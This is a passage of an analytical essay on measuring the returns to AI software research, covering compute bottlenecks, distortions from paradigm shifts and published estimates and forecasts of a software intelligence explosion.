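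The fifth step replaces one estimate of progress in image recognition with another. The commenter prefers the 16-month figure because it is measured against a fixed target, and so may leave out easy discoveries that came from working at ever larger scales. This is a sensible reason to lower r when hardware is fixed. But the switch cuts r by more than 40 per cent, and the difference between the two ImageNet estimates could be mostly noise.

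### From better software to more research labour

The value of c depends on whether a laboratory uses an improvement to run more copies of an AI researcher, to run them faster or to make each one more capable.

The number of copies is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If the laboratory reduces the number of parameters and the amount of text by the same factor, each falls by a factor of about 1.4, and so does the compute needed to run the model. Doubling training efficiency therefore increases the number of copies by a factor of only about 1.4, or half a doubling, so c is 0.5. If the method reduces only the amount of text, the model takes as much compute to run as before, and c is 0.

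Extra speed can be worth more than extra copies. With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by a factor of 1.4, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If everyone worked twice as fast and experiments took half as long, the pace would double. Matching that by adding researchers would take four times as many. In practice, faster thinking does not shorten training runs, so the advantage is smaller.

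The value of more capable models is the hardest part to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from an older study of the trade-off between training a better model and using more compute on each answer. They infer that raising e^ECI by 1 per cent is worth 0.15 to 0.3 per cent more copies. Multiplying by 6.5 converts this to training efficiency and gives a c of about 1 to 2, which fits the factor of 2 in the forum estimate. The evidence is thin because it combines studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. A laboratory also has to choose between a model that needs less compute and a more capable one, so adding the full benefit of both would count the same saving twice.

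Reports from inside laboratories provide a rough check. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, productivity would have risen by about 9 per cent per point, and the product of the three quantities would be about 0.56. For the product to reach 1, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

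This is an average over a period when AI went from being a minor aid to writing much of the code, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising. It also measures how AI helps human staff, who still do much of the research. The value of c after full automation could be quite different.

Converting quality into a number of copies has the same problem with new abilities as compute-equivalent gains do. Tadepalli points out that in the basic Jones model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have much impact on the world. If a research task needs an ability that the old model lacks, no number of old copies is equivalent to one new model. The gain in research labour then has no finite value, and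 no single c can describe it.

### Separating efficiency from the range of tasks

Tadepalli avoids part of this problem by dividing research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. Efficiency is the output AI produces on its tasks per unit of compute, and it grows as A^η. The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). An explosion then requires two separate returns to exceed 1:

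r_E = λ × η/β and r_C = λ × μ/((1 − σ) × β)

The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. Efficiency alone is not enough, because the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, and neither is taking over more tasks, because that spreads the same amount of AI labour over more work. Changing the unit from A to A^k divides η, μ and β by k, so neither return changes.

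A new ability is easier to handle in this model because it moves a task from people to AI and reduces the human share by a finite amount, even if the older AI model could never have done the task. Tadepalli estimates the speed of this shift from METR's time horizon and the lengths of METR's tasks, assuming research tasks have a similar distribution of lengths. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The central value of r_C is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

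The returns parameter for efficiency, r_E, has a central value of 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The central value is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by research input growth of 0.86 a year, where research input includes only staff. With Ho and Whitfill's input growth of 1.15, r_E would be 0.80.

Tadepalli considers inference efficiency the right quantity, and one source estimates that it grows at 1.17 a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Because that source covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli averages its estimate with three estimates of training efficiency. Averaging reduces dependence on one weak source but assumes that the two kinds of efficiency can share a unit. The inference estimate alone would give an r_E of 1.36. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli explicitly does not treat this figure as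 the probability of an explosion.

Some of the original difficulty remains within each task. If AI becomes better than any human at choosing which experiments to run, Tadepalli's model counts this as doing the same task more efficiently, so it still assumes that enough mediocre choices add up to one excellent choice.

### When experimental compute is fixed

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which would stay fixed while AI labour grew. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which research input is

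F = K^ε × L^(1 − ε)

where K is experimental compute, L is labour and ε is the compute weight, 0.67. If K is fixed and L grows as A^c, then F grows as A^(c × (1 − ε)), and the condition for acceleration becomes

(1 − ε) × c × r > 1

This divides every earlier value of r by about three.

| Software gain per year | r × (1 − 0.67) | c needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 0.13 | 7.7 |
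| 3 times | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 6 times | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 0.66 | 1.5 |

With c at 1, none of these rates is enough, and neither is the estimate of 1.89 from published papers, but with c at 2, the two highest rates are enough. The correction also makes the compute weight matter much more. Raising the weight from 0.59 to 0.75 changes the uncorrected r by only about 6 per cent, but it lowers the factor (1 − ε) from 0.41 to 0.25.

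The formula assumes that labour can partly replace compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider two alternatives, taking c to be 1. If labour replaces compute more easily than the formula assumes, the correction disappears in the long run and the threshold returns to r above 1. If it replaces compute less easily, the fixed compute eventually caps research input however much labour there is. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find as software advances, in which case human researchers alone could start one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

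Software progress can speed up greatly even under a firm cap. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post by Davidson, considers a case in which labour replaces compute slightly less easily than in Ho and Whitfill's formula. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. A decade of progress would then take four months, although progress would not keep accelerating.

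A separate objection is that better software makes experiments cheaper. Forethought notes that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Suppose the effective amount of experimental compute grows as A^d, just as labour grows as A^c. The condition then becomes

(ε × d + (1 − ε) × c) × r > 1

The correction vanishes if c and d are both 1, and it applies in full if d is 0. The right value depends on which experiments researchers need. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from models as capable as GPT-2, it can run more of these experiments on the same chips when training becomes more efficient. But if only experiments close in size to the latest model are useful, more efficient training does not let the laboratory run more of them, because the latest model uses the same amount of physical compute as before.

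Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily compute and labour replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies easy substitution, with an elasticity of 2.58. (Ho and Whitfill's formula uses a value of 1.) When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra labour brings no progress without extra experiments.

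They had only 27 yearly observations and no direct data on research compute. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments in their data was constant. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. Even then, only an organisation that could afford a frontier training run could check whether the improvements work at full scale.

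## Returns estimated across a change of paradigm

Researchers estimate r from a period of past progress, and most of the available periods include a change of paradigm. This can distort the estimate even when progress is measured in a consistent unit. A sudden leap may fall inside the period and look like a steady return to research, or fall just outside it and go uncounted. A method with a steeper performance curve improves relative to other methods whenever training runs get larger, and the estimate counts that improvement as the result of research. The reference task may also change partway through, often because the old one has become too easy.

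### One leap in a short series

Suppose r is 1 within any single paradigm, so each doubling of cumulative research input doubles software quality. Input then doubles ten times, and a change of paradigm during that period multiplies quality by another 100, which is 6.6 more doublings. Quality has doubled 16.6 times in all, and dividing by ten gives an r of 1.66. With the same change of paradigm, the estimate would be 4.3 if input had doubled only twice, 1.2 if it had doubled thirty times, and 1 if the data began just after the change.

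All four figures correctly describe their periods, but they are hard to use as forecasts. The right long-run value of r is 1.66 if a leap of this size comes with every ten doublings of input, and 1 if the leap never recurs. One leap is weak evidence of how often to expect others. If leaps arrive at random, seeing one is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per ten doublings, which puts r between 1.02 and 4.7. Even a period without any leap is compatible with an average of three, and so with an r of about 3.

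The chess program Stockfish made a leap of this kind in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses data on the program from 2013 to 2024 to estimate the r of 0.83 that Epoch AI reported. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4. The estimate of 0.83 is lower because it comes from a statistical model that allows for rare large jumps, which can attribute part of the 2020 gain to luck.

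The leap probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 2.4 and 0.83. To do so, it would have to account for about two-thirds of Stockfish's progress over the period. The ratio also overstates r when progress is slowing, and the exponents that Erdil and colleagues fitted imply that progress was slowing.

To check their model, they fitted it to the first 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. They chose 80 per cent so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. With an earlier cut, the fitted model would have predicted that jumps hardly ever happen, and the test data would have contained one. Even when the model was fitted to data that included the jump, it seldom produced another like it in simulations.

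### Gains that came with larger training runs

The Transformer's gain over LSTMs grows with compute, which can raise r without any new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines imply that the gain from the early-style Transformer grows roughly as the cube root of its training compute. If researchers had found nothing after the Transformer and compute had grown 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, the measured gain over LSTMs would still have grown by about 53 per cent a year, or 0.43 in natural logs. Dividing 0.43 by Ho and Whitfill's growth in research input, 1.15, gives an r of 0.37 that comes entirely from larger training runs.

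This makes r too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed. Forethought's August 2026 notes on scale-dependent algorithms estimate the size of the effect, using an earlier version of the Gundlach results. With compute growing as it did historically, training efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. If Ho and Whitfill's estimate shrank in the same proportion, their r of 0.95 would fall to about 0.5.

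The current version of the paper implies a smaller correction. Its total gain is a factor of 3,360 at 2023 compute, and its rounded constants give a factor of roughly 160 at 10^18 FLOP. Measured in doublings, the gain at 10^18 FLOP is about 63 per cent of the gain along the historical path, compared with slightly more than half in Forethought's calculation.

The choice of 10^18 FLOP as the fixed budget affects the result. The total along the historical path equals the gain at the path's final budget, so fixing compute at that budget would give the same total. At 10^25 FLOP, the same constants would give a total of about 31,000. But 10^18 FLOP is close to what notable models used in 2017, when the period began. A budget from the start of the period is the better comparison because a software intelligence explosion would also start from the hardware available at the time.

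Forethought notes that the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for nearly all of the fixed-compute gain, and that the doubling time would be far longer without it. On the current constants, the other changes give a factor of about 2.6 over the same eight years, or one doubling roughly every six years. This rate is much too low for software progress as a whole, because it leaves out better data and everything developers do after the main training run. But for improvements to the architecture, the estimate of r at fixed compute depends almost entirely on whether the period includes 2017, when Transformers were introduced.

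### When the reference task changes midway

Suppose research input doubles five times while researchers measure progress on reading tests, and the compute needed for a given score falls 32-fold, or five doublings. Models then answer nearly every question correctly, so researchers switch to programming tests. Input doubles five more times, and the compute needed for a given programming score falls 1,024-fold, or ten doublings. Joining the two halves gives 15 doublings of quality for ten of input, an r of 1.5. If the compute needed for a given reading score fell only another fourfold in the second half, using the reading tests throughout would give seven doublings of quality for the same input, an r of 0.7.

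The error can therefore go in either direction, since old tests tend to understate recent progress and new ones to overstate it.

Optimisation software provides a real example. A linear programming solver finds the best values for many variables subject to constraints, such as the cheapest delivery plan for a fleet of lorries. Mixed-integer problems, in which some variables must be whole numbers, are usually much harder. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a comparison of solvers from about 2001 and 2020. For 62 per cent of the mixed-integer problems in a recent benchmark, solving time fell from more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds. That is at least an 830-fold gain, but nobody knows how much longer than a day the old solvers would have taken. For linear programming, the gain in the same comparison was ninefold over 20 years.

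Hernandez and Brown describe an earlier series in which solvers doubled in speed every 13 months, measured on 1,892 mixed-integer problems over 21 years. The tests had a maximum search time. Older solvers probably reached this limit more often, which made them look faster than they were and the gain look smaller. Hernandez and Brown contrast this with their own AlexNet measure, which starts only once a network has shown that it can do the task. The solver series includes problems from before anyone could solve them within the limit, so it captures part of the value of a new ability, though only as a lower bound.

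These differences have a large effect on r. Linear programming solvers doubled in efficiency every 6.3 years, which gives a simple ratio of 1.5. If research on mixed-integer problems had grown at the same pace, a doubling time of 13 months would give a ratio of nearly 9. The periods and problems differ, so this is not a serious estimate, but someone could report either figure as the returns to research on optimisation software.

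### How exposed the published estimates are

Erdil and colleagues estimated r in five areas of software, and later work relies heavily on their results.

| Area | Period | Measure of output | Doubling time | r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | Training compute for a given accuracy | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Experience needed for a given score | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
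| Logic (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | Efficiency relative to hardware | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Solving speed | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | Computing time for a given strength | about 15 months | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |

For every area except Stockfish, the three researchers had only one average growth rate. An average can't show whether progress was steady or came in a single leap, and it leaves no data for testing the model. They therefore started with a very wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the average growth rate to narrow it. The narrow ranges in the table depend heavily on the assumed model, including an assumption about how fast progress was at the beginning, so Epoch AI, where all three worked, puts more weight on the Stockfish estimate.

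The image recognition series has the most obvious problems. It starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's large improvement over its competitors. It also covers a decade in which training runs grew enormously and Vision Transformers arrived, so part of the measured gain may come from scale. The two problems bias the estimate of r in opposite directions.

The change of paradigm also affects the measure of research input. Erdil and colleagues counted people who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, and few people were working on that combination in 2012. Their figures imply that the number grew by about 89 per cent a year, partly because researchers moved over from older methods. If they had counted everyone in computer vision, and that number had grown by 20 per cent a year, the ratio would have been about 5 instead of 1.45. They acknowledge that a narrow count can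 grow much faster than a broad one when a field is new.

A SAT solver determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The evidence for progress in these solvers comes from an experiment described in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Researchers ran 2019 solvers on hardware from around 1999 and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware, and the two combinations solved a similar number of problems. Erdil and colleagues inferred that software had improved about as fast as hardware, and assumed the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

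The two-year figure is therefore an inference, and it averages over problems on which progress was much faster or slower. But the experiment gave the old method more computing power and recorded what it could do. People who measure AI progress almost never do this. A comparable test for language models would train an LSTM with today's computing power.

Linear programming is probably the least exposed to a single leap. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the progress of modern optimisation solvers came from decades of small improvements, not from any single technique. Averaging over many problems of varying difficulty can also smooth out leaps, as Hernandez and Brown point out for the older solver series.

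Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's 2025 report on automated AI research, take all five of these values of r and add a rough one for algorithms in general. For problems with large datasets, the median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year. Between 1970 and 2014, employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. Together, these rates give an r of about 4. The size of the dataset matters because some of the best new algorithms save more computation on larger problems. The median also hides wide variation, since close to half of the families barely improved.

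Eth and Davidson recognise that efficiency leaves out new abilities, and they think these have done far more than cheaper computation to make AI useful. They suggest that including new abilities might make r up to twice as high, and that improvements after the main training run might make it up to twice as high again. Their best guess is between 1 and 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 because fixed hardware would limit experiments and researchers would have no new scale at which to look for easy improvements. Both adjustments go in the right direction, but their sizes are guesses, and whether the estimate is above the threshold of 1 depends on which guess is larger.

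### Does scale dependence make an explosion less likely?

Epoch AI's newsletter essay on software progress argues that existing estimates of r are too high. The models behind them assume that progress comes from research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments. None explicitly accounts for existing methods becoming more valuable as training runs grow. If the gains from this effect disappear when training runs stop growing, historical data overstate what automated researchers could achieve.

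The essay also corrects r upward. Some earlier estimates assumed that software efficiency improves threefold a year, but the essay's author now thinks the rate is closer to tenfold. With Ho and Whitfill's figure for growth in research input, the faster rate raises r from 0.95 to 2.0. If the correction for scale then reduced r by the same proportion as in Forethought's calculation, r would be about 1.1, close to where the debate began. The author still concludes that an explosion is possible but less likely than he previously thought.

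The limit on training runs might not apply to better data, because automated researchers could keep improving data on fixed hardware. The essay's author doubts that automated researchers would easily find architectures with huge gains at fixed compute, since human researchers would probably have found them already. But he accepts that this reasoning may not apply to a very large number of highly capable AI researchers.

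Forethought accepts in its notes that the past rate at fixed compute was lower, but questions whether it predicts the future rate. If different methods are useful at each scale, the methods available at 10^18 FLOP are weak evidence about those available at 10^27 or 10^32. If an explosion began after a large increase in compute, there might be many methods to find that nobody could have used before. Larger runs would also make such methods easier to recognise. At the scale of training in 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat a well-tuned LSTM, because the gain from the Transformer is so large that a factor of 100 might remain despite the poor design.

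This is a good reason to be less certain about r, but it only weakly supports expecting a higher value. A new scale could just as easily hold fewer useful methods than the last one. Forethought offers only loose analogies for expecting more, such as that organising 10,000 people well brings greater gains than organising ten.

When hardware stops growing, automated researchers can look for the improvements that human researchers have not yet found at the latest scale. They might find many quickly, especially if the latest increase in compute was large and recent. Without further increases in compute, though, the difficulty of finding more would rise faster than it did in the past. A high r at first, followed by a steep decline, is compatible with both arguments.

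Scale dependence also affects proposals to limit AI development. Forethought discusses one that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If much of that decline depended on training runs getting larger, a cap would work better than its supporters expect, and restricting research would be less necessary. A plan called AI 2040 would instead let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. This plan would be harder to enforce, because larger runs would keep making good methods more valuable and easier to spot.

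### From r to a forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is the work by Davidson and Thomas Houlden behind the central r of 1.2. They simulate what happens after AI systems replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. From then on, each doubling of software takes

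2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The parameter p, with a median of 0.3, measures how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work in parallel.

In the invented series with one leap, someone could estimate r at either 1 or 1.66. Every doubling takes equally long if r is 1, but about 8 per cent less time than the one before if r is 1.66. If r stayed at 1.66, progress would be 12 times as fast after 30 doublings.

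In the simulation, r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software. An r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after one-sixth of the distance to the limits, while one that starts at 1.7 does so after about two-fifths. Overestimating the starting r therefore makes simulated progress accelerate faster and for longer.

Forethought estimates about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years will. Another version of the simulation starts earlier, with AI systems that automate research gradually. It uses a median r of 1.7 and puts the limits three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of three years in one rises only from 56 to 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years in one rises from 17 to 32 per cent. Several assumptions change together, so r is not the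 only cause, but the initial speed-up seems to produce much of the moderate acceleration, while the extreme outcomes depend more on r and the limits.

The central estimate already corrects for fixed hardware by changing the doubling time on ImageNet from 9 months to 16. The resulting factor of 9/16 is close to the 7/13 ratio in Forethought's later notes on language models. Applying both factors would count the same effect twice.

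### Years of progress and the distance to the limits

The simulation assumes smooth trends. Davidson and Houlden do not model the possibility that superhuman AI finds a new paradigm, or that the present one stops producing improvements. They say this leads them to underestimate the chances of both very fast and very slow progress. A change of paradigm would also affect the units of the forecast.

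They count a tenfold increase in effective compute as one year of progress because effective compute has grown by roughly that much each year. About half of this growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from software. They estimate that the limits of software are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research, which they describe as 6 to 16 years of progress.

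To get this range, they first assume that training such a system takes 10^28 FLOP. A human brain uses an estimated 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning, so matching its efficiency would save about four orders of magnitude, or between two and six allowing for uncertainty. They then add four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, such as better teaching material, algorithms free of biological constraints, and faster communication between copies.

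Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the limits for all software relies partly on the performance curve of one paradigm. One of the largest possible contributions to the estimate, up to five orders of magnitude, comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. The rule suggests that a brain has far too little experience for its number of connections. But DeepMind derived the rule from Transformers, and Davidson and Houlden admit that the best balance between experience and connections could be completely different for a brain.

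They write that a major change of paradigm could bring massive progress without much growth in effective compute. By definition, a large enough improvement should increase effective compute, so the claim seems contradictory, but only because the reference method has changed.

Suppose that doubling compute in a new paradigm improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Researchers then make the new method 100 times more efficient, which is equivalent to about 6.6 doublings of compute. Each doubling is worth three orders of magnitude of compute under the old method, so the whole improvement is worth about 20. If a year of progress is defined as a tenfold gain in efficiency, a forecaster who measures against the old method would record 20 years of progress, and one who measures against the new method would record two. If the old method could never match the new one, the first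 forecaster would record an infinite number of years.

The distance to the limits changes in the same way. A distance of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude under the old method is only about 0.6 to 1.6 under the new one. The 20 orders of magnitude in the example would exceed the furthest limit in the forecast. Either such a steep performance curve is impossible over that range, or the estimated limits apply only to something like the present paradigm.

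A forecaster can use either reference method but has to express r, the distance to the limits and the yearly rate in the same unit. An r of 1.2 under the old method becomes about 0.12 under the new one, because the same improvement amounts to roughly a tenth as many doublings in the new unit. The conversion to research labour rises tenfold to compensate, so the forecast should stay the same. A forecaster who combined the new r with the old limits, or compared it with the usual threshold of 1, would wrongly predict that progress soon fades.

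Davidson and Houlden also describe progress through examples. Going from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years, and going from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took about three more. A "year" of progress in this sense is a third of such an improvement in what models can do, so nobody has to estimate how much compute GPT-2's method would have needed to match ChatGPT. But this unit is much vaguer, because the two improvements involved different abilities and may not have been equally large. The second also includes the arrival of reasoning models, so a forecast that uses recent years as its unit already includes a change of paradigm.
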